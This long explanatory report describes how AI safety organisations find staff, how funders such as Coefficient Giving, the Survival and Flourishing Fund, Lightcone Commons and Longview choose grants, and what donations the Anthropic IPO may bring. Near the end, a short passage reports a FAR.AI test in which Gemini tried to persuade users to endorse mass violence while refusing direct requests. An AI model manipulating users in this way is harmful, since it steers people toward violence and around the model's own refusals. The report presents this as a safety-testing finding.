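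4. The headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300 people, removes the poor matches, adds anyone the system missed and sends the result to the manager.
5. The manager invites people on the list to apply or to suggest someone else.

A search once again takes two to five hours. The time that automation saved on finding names now goes into choosing among them.

The service is growing quickly. De Santis (2026), who also works at 80,000 Hours, reports that it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and has placed more than 40 people since 2025. Hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times that quarter, about 11 times per search. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026) identifies the quarter as the second of 2026 and reports 51% more searches than in the first.

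According to the same advertisement, the person hired was on the headhunters' list about one time in six. Roughly half of the people hired had never been in the database, so the headhunters pick out about a third of the hires they could have found there. Even if they never missed one, their list would include the person hired only about half the time, which is why 80,000 Hours wanted to hire someone to enlarge the database.

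Ruth can add herself to the database by sharing her details through the user portal or the chatbot. 80,000 Hours also hopes to get candidates' details from fellowships and training programmes, with their permission. The new database manager would have to make sure staff could explain where each record came from and whether the person would be comfortable with its use.

### Other advisers, courses and fellowships

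Ruth could also try Probably Good, which advises people across many causes and career stages. In *We grew ~10x last year*, its staff name this breadth as their main difference from other services. The service would suit her if she weren't yet convinced about AI. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) reports that the organisation had roughly doubled the capacity of its one-to-one service by November 2025.

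Successif helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk and reserves most of its individual sessions for this group. Its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people, so clients often have more than one. High Impact Professionals also works with experienced people, mainly through its Impact Accelerator Program, and estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025. The *Jobs* page of AISafety.com, a directory for the AI safety field, lists the skills and minimum experience each opening requires, so job seekers can quickly rule out posts they aren't qualified for.

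An adviser might tell Ruth to get some training before she applies for jobs. BlueDot Impact runs online courses that introduce newcomers to AI safety. SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time research projects, which they can do remotely while keeping a job or studying. MATS offers a more intensive research fellowship of about three months with an established mentor. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical expertise in the United States government and in think tanks.

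Fellowships also let employers see how someone works. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague who had it, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so a bad choice wastes scarce supervision. MATS runs such a fellowship and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the same reasoning explains why the funders of Timaeus relied on a mentor's knowledge of Hoogland.

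### Why applicants feel misled

Many people follow this advice and apply for many jobs without being hired. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 jobs since January of that year. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one, at Open Philanthropy, more than 1,200. Ball argued that repeated calls to consider a career in effective altruism could start to look like a pyramid scheme if the movement had no room for the people it attracted.

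In February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money and excellent applicants did not create more jobs if the problems they worked on were so urgent. A commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, but people who drove across town for nothing will not come back. Another commenter, who had small children and had not attended a famous university, asked whether it was worth applying at all.

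Employers answer that the number of applicants is misleading. One respondent to Ball thought that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications were probably automated or careless. An 80,000 Hours staff member who had run five hiring rounds reported 91 to 137 applicants for each. Animal Advocacy Careers, which serves a neighbouring field, had to readvertise 18% of its highest-impact vacancies and 2.5% of the rest. This suggests that employers struggled to fill the most important posts, though the cause could have been either a shortage of good candidates or overly demanding employers.

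The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board gave Nick two reasons for the rejections. Many applicants have impressive records but lack the specific skills or field knowledge a post requires, and many organisations have too few managers to take on more staff. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports the first reason, because the hiring managers BlueDot spoke to wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. The MATS interviews support the second.

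Nick accepted that growth was hard but thought the answer supported the complaint. Technology companies that urgently needed staff during the COVID-19 pandemic hired imperfect matches and trained them. Nick argued that if a shortage of managers prevents organisations from hiring, funders should pay for managers and training.

80,000 Hours' experience gives this some support. When asked in May 2026 why the organisation had only 50 staff after 15 years, Koehler blamed several changes of chief executive, the work that hiring demands of senior staff, and a philosophy of hiring slowly with a high bar. Koehler thought the organisation had probably followed this philosophy too closely and that not growing sooner was likely a mistake.

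A high bar makes sense if the best candidate is much better than the next. In the 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders, the median respondent valued the gap between first and second choice at $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. Only seven people seem to have answered this question, and they were judging their own decisions. A commenter on Ball's post doubted that employers could measure the difference so finely, because they might well choose someone else if they repeated a hiring round with the same applicants but new test questions.

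Long selection tests also place the burden of this caution on the applicants who fail them. A recruiter in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* agreed that seven hours was a huge commitment for someone with a job or a family, but thought a few roles might justify a test of that length.

The dispute intensified in May 2026, when lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, appealed for applicants to Coefficient Giving's AI teams and said that the organisation had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that such appeals led thousands of capable people to put in a lot of work, only for the organisation to reject them all. He had stopped urging suitable friends to respond. In June a commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email for the same jobs, which said that there had been over 1,500 applications.

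lukeprog had explained that some generalist posts suited recent graduates, but that the organisation could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. It often ended a round with fewer hires than planned because too few applicants met its standard. Both sides can be right about the facts. Organisations are short of people who can lead a project or supervise others, while many of those who answer a general appeal need supervision themselves. An advertisement that said so would spare some of them the effort, though it might also deter good candidates who underrate themselves, which is why several recruiters resist the idea.

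People whom 80,000 Hours turns down for career advice lose much less time, but the rejection can still hurt. Its staff tell them not to treat it as a judgement of their prospects. The reason may be that no adviser currently knows of a suitable job or introduction, and the staff admit they make mistakes. They often suggest another adviser or send a free book, and they welcome new applications, particularly from people whose circumstances have changed. The head of the advising team has written about being rejected by the service while running a university group.

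Rejected applicants can now use the chatbot straight away, and one told Addison and colleagues that it made 80,000 Hours' approach available to more people. Ruth would still have to guess her chances of speaking to a human adviser, because the page inviting her to apply explains what the staff look for but not how many applicants they accept.

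## How do grantmakers choose which researchers to fund?

Suppose Ruth applied for a grant instead of a job, asking for six months' pay to test an idea for protecting AI models from theft. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member would investigate her and her plan. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several outside evaluators would estimate what her project could do with each additional dollar, and software would turn their estimates into a recommendation. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a small committee would discuss her application. On Manifund, a single regrantor could agree to fund her within days.

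The funders also differ greatly in size. These figures for 2025 are estimates, pieced together mostly from public grant lists and announcements:

| Funder | How it chooses | Money given in 2025 (estimate) | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | Staff investigation | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | S-process | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
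| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast grants | $10 million (average raised per year) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Manifund | Regranting and open fundraising | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Committee | About $3 million a year | Unknown | Unknown |
| BlueDot Impact | Fast grants | None until 2026 | 0 | None |

The averages are rough. Coefficient Giving does not publish all its grants, and one of the two funds behind its figure also supports work beyond AI, including projects that Coefficient Giving expects to strengthen the effective altruism movement. AI accounts for 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Some money is counted twice because funds give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving's average grant is about seventy times Manifund's, which helps explain why the two spend such different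 amounts of time on each decision.

### Staff investigation at Coefficient Giving

Grants at Coefficient Giving begin in one of three ways, according to Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), one of its managing directors. A researcher may send a proposal, often in response to a public request for proposals that describes the work the funder wants to support. A past grantee may need a renewal, and staff look especially for strong groups that could grow quickly. Or, in what is called active grantmaking, staff may notice that nobody is doing some important piece of work, sketch a project, find a founder and help launch it. In May 2026, Muehlhauser's list of projects that still needed a founder included a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for verifying international agreements.

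The staff have moved towards active grantmaking because they expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, and because many gaps have attracted no good applications. Active grantmaking takes far more of their time per dollar granted, so they closed their request for proposals on AI governance to make room for it. This leaves researchers they don't know with one fewer place to send ideas in that field.

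When a proposal arrives, the grantmaker asks how much the project would matter if it went well and whether the applicants could carry it out. Applicants present themselves in a good light, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and to experts who can judge the work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes an applicant, based on a blend of several real cases, whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get along with their current team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count the episode against the proposal and, if the grant goes ahead, how to monitor the situation.

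Formal calculation plays a smaller part in choosing researchers than in ranking problems. Grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on rules of thumb, intuition, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They reserve calculation for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress.

Grantmakers can also change a proposal before they approve it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. A grantmaker there could ask for a budget that expanded one part of a project and shrank another, suggest a new staff position, or make the second half of the money depend on reaching agreed milestones. Hazell once suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The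 institute had already considered the idea, and it decided to go ahead because of Hazell's advice and grant.

Once satisfied, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for senior colleagues, who approve it or challenge it. Hazell points out that a grant may look obvious to someone who has spent months in a field but not to a chief executive with many other duties. A good part of the job is therefore explaining and arguing for proposals inside the organisation. The donor's preferences also limit which grants can be made, and Good Ventures has stopped funding some subjects that Coefficient Giving's staff had previously supported.

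Weeks varied, but Hazell guesses that a third of the time went on work other than grants, such as advising grantees on strategy, writing memos, hiring and making introductions. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes requests for proposals, pitches research ideas to promising people and steers applicants towards more ambitious plans. After a grant, the grantmaker and grantee may talk every other week or only once a year.

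This method lets grantmakers consider each grant in depth and hear things that applicants would not put in writing. Each grantmaker is responsible for at least $10 million a year on average, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). That would be about six grants at the average grant size for 2025, although some grantmakers handle several times as much money.

Grantmakers can decide quickly when they have to. Catherine Brewer, another of the grantmakers, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. A grant let them start an organisation, and she thinks the grantmakers would probably have lost them if they had decided more slowly. But Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long, or fail, because nobody had time to examine them.

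It is less clear whether active grantmaking is worth the time it takes. Commenting on lukeprog's post, Aaron Scher argued that starting new projects in a young field is usually very hard, and asked for much more evidence that funders can do it well. Another commenter, Buhl, who had worked on launching organisations, thought it usually better to start one project yourself than to persuade others to start two, because a vision is hard to pass on and most capable founders are already busy. Buhl also asked why the staff did not investigate less. Hazell replied that funders in AI safety had become less demanding about this over the past year.

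### The S-process

For each funding round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors agree on four to twelve temporary evaluators to read the applications, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. Past evaluators have included a newsletter writer, academics and the heads of research groups. The "S" in "S-Process" stands for simulation, because the evaluators and donors can immediately see how a change of opinion would alter the grants.

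The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains how one of its rounds works. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how that value falls as the grant grows. The donor draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how valuable it would be to give that person more money to allocate. A program then takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving some of that evaluator's money to the applicant where the evaluator thinks it would now do the most good. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them, redraw their curves and run the program again. The donor can still adjust the result after the last meeting.

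In an invented example with only a few large steps, a donor has $600,000 and two evaluators, Amira and Ben, are judging a research lab, a training course and a policy group.

The donor first decides how far to trust Amira and Ben to allocate $600,000. Letting Amira allocate $100,000 is worth 10 points to the donor, and each further $100,000 is worth one point less. For Ben, the first $100,000 is worth 8 points, and the value falls at the same rate. The six highest values are 10, 9, 8 and 7 for Amira and 8 and 7 for Ben, so Amira gets $400,000 to allocate and Ben gets $200,000.

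Amira and Ben then score what each applicant could do with its first $100,000, its second and so on, whoever provides the money:

| | Amira: lab | Amira: course | Amira: policy group | Ben: lab | Ben: course | Ben: policy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third $100,000 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

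The program alternates between them until Ben's money runs out:

| Turn | Whose money | Goes to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amira's | Lab (first $100,000) | 10 |
| 2 | Ben's | Policy group (first) | 9 |
| 3 | Amira's | Lab (second) | 8 |
| 4 | Ben's | Course (first) | 6 |
| 5 | Amira's | Lab (third) | 6 |
| 6 | Amira's | Course (second) | 5 |

The lab ends with $300,000, the course with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000. Because Ben gave the course its first $100,000 on turn 4, Amira's next payment went to the lab. She scored the course's first $100,000 at 7, the lab's third at 6 and the course's second at 5.

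The donor's trust also affects the outcome. If Amira and Ben had received $300,000 each, Ben would have taken turn 6. His money would have gone to the policy group, and the course would have ended with half as much.

The policy group got $100,000 even though Amira saw no value in it. The fund intends such outcomes, and its announcements explain that the procedure generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that all of them are excited to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, despite two asterisks on its entry. Each asterisk marks an evaluator who publicly opposes the grant, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Since 2024, the program has modestly offset its preference for projects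 with a single enthusiastic backer by adding an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. This evaluator accounted for about a tenth of the money recommended in 2025.

Depending on a few enthusiastic evaluators can make an applicant's income hard to predict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, was recommended for $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025, while the total recommended across the round nearly doubled. One group of three evaluators accounted for 97% of the institute's 2025 sum. Part of the difference between the years may reflect what the institute asked for. Most of the 2025 sum was also a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. Such pledges made up 28% of the money recommended across the whole round.

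Curves let a fund calculate how it would divide a larger budget, which simple yes-or-no decisions do not. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its program again with imaginary extra money and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $1.2 million if it had been $15 million larger.

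A full round takes months, so the fund also gives selected people budgets for early payments, called speculation grants. If the evaluators later recommend more, the fund deducts the early payment from the total. If they recommend less, the applicant keeps the full early payment. However, an applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure that the evaluators will consider the project, so they must first convince one of the people with a budget.

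Evaluators are short of time. One who has taken part in four rounds reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that they had over 200 applications to assess in the 2026 round, even after this early filter. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per application and no time for meetings. This evaluator always spends longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt that the process "was clearly breaking down". But they support the method and think better software and more help from staff would solve much of the problem.

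Scott Alexander, who has also been an evaluator, asked lukeprog how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method and Coefficient Giving's could both be right. The fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

lukeprog answered that good groups may still need money because they want a variety of donors, or because Coefficient Giving has not yet had time to look at them again. lukeprog also had private information that cast doubt on some of the fund's choices, and noted that responding to applications takes much less time and knowledge than creating new projects. This is a reasonable account of why the two methods differ in cost. It doesn't show that the slower one chooses better, because outsiders can't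 examine the private information. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving share some of it with the fund.

### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, opened a version of it to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if other donors matched it and about $5 million from Moskovitz.

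Donors can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or do both. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a donor with $3 million to give might want a project to receive $100,000, while a donor with $1 million wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

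Several changes address complaints about the older fund. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field and don't have to attend meetings. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant. Staff screen each application and give it star ratings before the evaluators read it. This saves time, but one commenter asked how much the staff's preferences would influence where the money goes.

Evaluators also earn 2% of whatever donors give on their advice, separate from the platform's 3% fee. An evaluator whose advice led to $5 million in donations would earn $100,000, which could pay for much more careful work than 30 hours allows. The commission also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like.

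Nobody on the platform can veto a grant, so a project needs only one supporter, whether it is strange but promising or everyone else considers it harmful.

Habryka planned a round every three months. Someone who applied just after the first deadline, on 23 August, would have waited until about 23 January for an answer, and a commenter complained that this was slow. Habryka replied that later deadlines would be less rigid and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. In the meantime, donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them grants a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round awards to that project goes back into that person's budget.

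### Committee review at the Long-Term Future Fund

Ruth's request would suit the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants usually range from $5,000 to $200,000. The fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains that in early 2019 its managers voted independently, then talked until they reached a consensus. The Centre for Effective Altruism then checked that each grant fitted its charitable purposes.

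Voting before the discussion lets each manager form an opinion before hearing a confident colleague. Deciding by consensus afterwards makes it harder for one person's friendship or dislike to determine the outcome. But it may also filter out the unusual projects that the S-process protects, since a single keen manager has to persuade the others.

Funders that make small grants must decide how much one person should get to live on, a decision larger funders can leave to their grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have usually offered new and unproven researchers about 70% of what they would earn in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 at a technology company would receive about $105,000. In the comments on the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a reader asked why the managers did not use academic salaries, since many grantees do academic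 work. One reply was that professors are also rewarded with prestige and job security, whereas the fund can offer only money.

Investigating a $20,000 application can take nearly as long as investigating a much larger one, so a fund that makes many small grants distributes little money per hour of work. The Long-Term Future Fund now has about one full-time staff member. It is in transition, warns applicants of possible delays and has not published a payout report for a long time.

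The fund has also begun to rely on Lightcone Commons. It offered about $2 million to the platform's first round, a large part of the estimated $3 million it gives in a year. Caleb Parikh, who heads the fund, is one of the platform's evaluators. The platform has imported recent applications to the fund, so a researcher who applied to the committee may get an answer from someone else.

### Regranting and fast grants

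Manifund's regrantors don't need a committee's approval to make a grant, and the platform can complete one in days. This suits applicants who need money quickly and whose work a regrantor already understands, as Hubinger understood Hoogland's. Very small grants are also worthwhile, because a regrantor who knows the applicant has much less to investigate.

A Manifund regrant is only as good as the regrantor's judgement, and applicants whom no regrantor knows are at a disadvantage. Anyone can also raise money openly on the platform, which reduces that disadvantage a little. Manifund publishes its grants and the discussion around them, so outsiders can see bad decisions.

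The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also specialises in making grants quickly. It pools money from several donors to fill gaps that cannot wait for a normal funding round. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it has raised about $30 million in three years. It makes some of its grants through Manifund.

BlueDot Impact, which runs the introductory courses, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. It planned to increase this funding from $400,000 to about $4 million. A funder that also teaches can see how its students work before they apply, though it will know them better than other applicants.

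Fast grants work best when a mistake would do little harm. If a researcher's idea fails after six months, the donor has lost one modest salary and learned something about the researcher. A project that could provoke a political backlash may do damage much larger than the grant, so a second opinion is worth a few weeks' delay.

### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

The field is so small that the people best placed to judge an applicant are often friends, former colleagues or rivals. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, for example, one of the evaluators was Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was an applicant. The six evaluators in Soares's group together recommended only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million, which gives some reassurance. Outsiders can check this because the fund publishes its figures by group, but they cannot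 see what the evaluators said to one another.

Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the new platform, and is also one of the platform's evaluators. Lightcone received a recommendation of $1.3 million in the same 2025 round. Donors can choose which evaluators to follow, so they can discount one whose interests worry them, provided they know about those interests. The platform lets evaluators use pseudonyms, and three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve evaluators in 2025 remained anonymous.

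Coefficient Giving discloses less. Confidentiality lets former colleagues speak frankly about an applicant and protects some security and policy work that publicity would harm, but it leaves rejected applicants guessing why they failed. Money also makes honest conversation harder. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that applicants flatter them and can mistake a passing remark for a condition of the grant. Hazell met some dishonest applicants, but fewer than expected.

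### What happened to past grants

Funders have published successes more often than systematic results. Alexander Berger gives the example of a $250,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2019 to the programme that became MATS, then a side project of some Stanford students. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a striking return on a small grant, but Berger chose the example knowing how it had turned out. Hazell admits that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, and jokes that readers will have to trust him.

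Failures are harder to find than successes and are described more vaguely. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted certain grants, but gave no names. A few of these grants were based on poor judgement or faulty research. Others did harm, such as by supporting advocacy that caused a political backlash or weak research that discredited a promising approach. Coefficient Giving largely funds 80,000 Hours, and one of its former employees wrote the article, so the admissions are more persuasive than the praise. A commenter on lukeprog's post called Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public review of what had gone wrong.

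The Long-Term Future Fund has sometimes publicly explained its second thoughts about grants. In 2023, one of its managers looked back at a $200,000 grant to Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The grant seemed considerably more expensive in hindsight, because start-up valuations had fallen and money for effective altruism had become scarcer. The manager was still broadly glad the fund had made it, partly because Manifold was branching out into the experiments with regranting that became Manifund.

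The fund's yearly announcements record S-process grants from $2 million in 2019 to $34 million in 2025. They show what evaluators expected to be valuable, but finding out how often the evaluators were right would require following up with grantees, including those whose projects quietly ended. Lightcone Commons partly addresses this problem for its direct grants by encouraging donors to give larger budgets to people whose past choices are rated highly by later evaluators. But the later evaluators come from the same small field and may make the same mistakes.

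## How are wealthy donors matched to research, and why does money wait?

Many rich people who might pay for work on existential risk know little about it and have no staff to read applications. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy look for these people, explain the risks and recommend grants. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, advisers may have far more money to direct than they have ever handled, but much of it is still in shares that their owners cannot yet sell or give away.

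### How Longview advises a donor

Maya, an invented donor, has sold a software company and wants to give away $2 million a year. She has read about the dangers of AI but knows nobody who works on them. Ruth has turned her idea for protecting AI models from theft into a five-person research group, which needs $400,000.

Maya would qualify for Longview's full service, which is for people who give over $1 million a year, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. A friend might introduce her. Longview asks for such introductions and lets the introducer decide how its staff should approach the donor.

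An adviser then finds out what Maya knows and cares about, arranges briefings on the risks she has not studied, and introduces her to experts and other donors. The adviser also helps her decide which risks to concentrate on and whether to pay projects directly or through a fund. Longview holds invitation-only meetings for philanthropists and specialists. It has introduced three of its donors to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and all three later signed, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*.

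While Maya is learning, grantmakers at Longview Philanthropy are looking for projects. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, they choose promising fields by importance, tractability and neglectedness, then draw up a long list of projects from their own research and their network of experts. Longview employs a specialist in AI security, who would probably handle Ruth's group.

The investigation has two stages. In the first, the grantmaker asks what the grant's biggest effects would be, how competent the main people are, how similar work has turned out and why the project might fail. The grantmaker also asks what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for Ruth's group anyway, Maya's $400,000 would mainly let Coefficient Giving spend the same sum on whatever it funded next. In the second stage, the grantmaker settles the remaining questions,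 agrees a final budget and writes down predictions about the results. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two of its staff members consider it exceptional.

Maya receives a written report covering how the work could reduce the risk, the best case against the grant, and why Longview recommends it anyway. It includes numerical predictions, such as a 60% chance that an AI company will test the group's method within a year. The person who investigated the project may talk to her directly, since some of Longview's grantmakers also advise donors.

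If Maya agrees, Longview checks the group's registration and governance and helps transfer the money. At later check-ins, its staff compare the results with what they expected and ask whether they would make the same grant again. A renewal requires a new investigation. After several years, Maya could check whether the events that Longview called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. Outsiders can't easily do this, because the reports go to donors.

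In 2025 Longview added a lighter service for people who give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it. They get an introductory call and a choice of recommended grants, matched to their interests, country and industry. Longview also offers dinners for groups of possible donors. When it announced the service, it had already held events for finance professionals and employees of a technology company.

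### Private and public funds

Maya could leave the choice of grants to Longview's grantmakers by paying into one of its private funds, which are for donors giving over $100,000. AI is the largest subject. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund of that name raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The fund needs money in hand for urgent requests, so the remaining $8.9 million does not prove that it was slow.

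Longview Philanthropy sends its private funds' reports to donors and does not publish them. It says this allows the funds to support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Secrecy makes sense for some security work, but it also means that researchers looking for money, and other funders deciding where they are needed, know little about what the funds have already supported.

Until 2026, anyone could give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which published annual reports. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690, and made six grants. Longview then closed it, accepting only donations that arrived by 30 September 2026. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, running a public fund for several causes takes sustained attention, and Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The decision is easy to understand, because the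 public fund granted a little over $3.5 million in four years, less than a third of what the Frontier AI Fund paid out in its first nine months.

| Way to give | Who can use it | Who chooses the grants | Who sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual recommendations | Donors giving over $100,000 a year, with a fuller service above $1 million | The donor | The donor |
| Private funds | Donors giving over $100,000 | Longview | Donors and serious prospective donors |
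| Emerging Challenges Fund (closed in 2026) | Anyone | Longview | Anyone |

Small donors still have other choices. Longview suggests the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can, although Longview's staff have not evaluated it in depth. EA Funds, which also houses the Long-Term Future Fund, is launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. EA Funds staff credit the success of their Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time head who hired a strong team, and they hope to repeat that success.

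Donors can also trust an adviser on one subject but not on another. One reader who commented on Longview's account of its 2025 work endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but had mild doubts about the private Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The reader expected that fund to draw people into asking whether present AIs are conscious, with little effect on what kinds of digital minds people eventually create in vast numbers. The fund's manager replied that the fund aimed to influence the long-term future, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to do so. The two funds are separate, so Maya can support one without deciding who is right.

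Sizeable funding has since become available for research on digital minds. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered grants for applied work, typically from $50,000 to $2 million, and research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year plus expenses.

### How much money advisers move

Longview Philanthropy directed about $100 million between 2018 and 2024. It passed $50 million for 2025 before the year ended, and in its job advertisement *Head of Development Operations* (2025) it expected to finish above $60 million. By spring 2026 it put its 2025 total at more than $70 million and was aiming for about $200 million in 2026, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* (2026).

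These totals include gifts that donors made directly on Longview's advice. They do not show how much the donors would have given without that advice, or to whom. Without Longview, a donor already planning to support AI safety might have found some of the same groups, while one with no prior interest in AI might have given nothing to the field.

The number of people doing the work has grown more slowly. Longview started 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, so its target was about $20 million per grantmaker. It had around 25 staff that spring and planned to reach at least 35 by the end of the year. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), a job advertisement from June, allows for "very brief and rapid investigations" when a grant needs no more.

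Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they make from their companies, works on a smaller scale. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and its members made five grants for advanced AI in the first half of 2026, worth about $1.16 million in total. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists them:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
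|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force, also testing for manipulation |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

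The two grants for manipulation tests had a deadline because the European Union's AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce rules on advanced AI on 2 August 2026 and needed tests to use that power well. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has an interest in presenting its grantees well, but the example shows why a grant can lose much of its value if it arrives a few months late.

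Coefficient Giving is by far the largest adviser as well as the largest funder. In May 2026, lukeprog wrote that the organisation expected to move around $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI work that year. It was also advising dozens of other donors to AI safety, some of whom could give billions.

### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that this 80% is worth $112 billion at the offer price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

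The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding, and their value can rise or fall quickly with the share price. Early in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the same pledges were worth about $38 billion.

Anthropic plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the valuation on the day of the flotation. When employees give shares to charity, the company matches the gift with a special class of its own stock. The flotation will make many of its roughly 5,300 employees millionaires, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

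Some of the employees' money may then enter donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at charities. The donor contributes shares, claims the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The gift is irrevocable, but American law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity, so researchers can wait a long time for it. These accounts held more than $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and over a third of them make no grants in a typical year.

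Anthropic's accounts show a similar gap between giving and spending. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company told prospective investors about a charitable expense that involved no cash. Shareholders can bear the cost of donated shares well before any charity sells them and hires someone.

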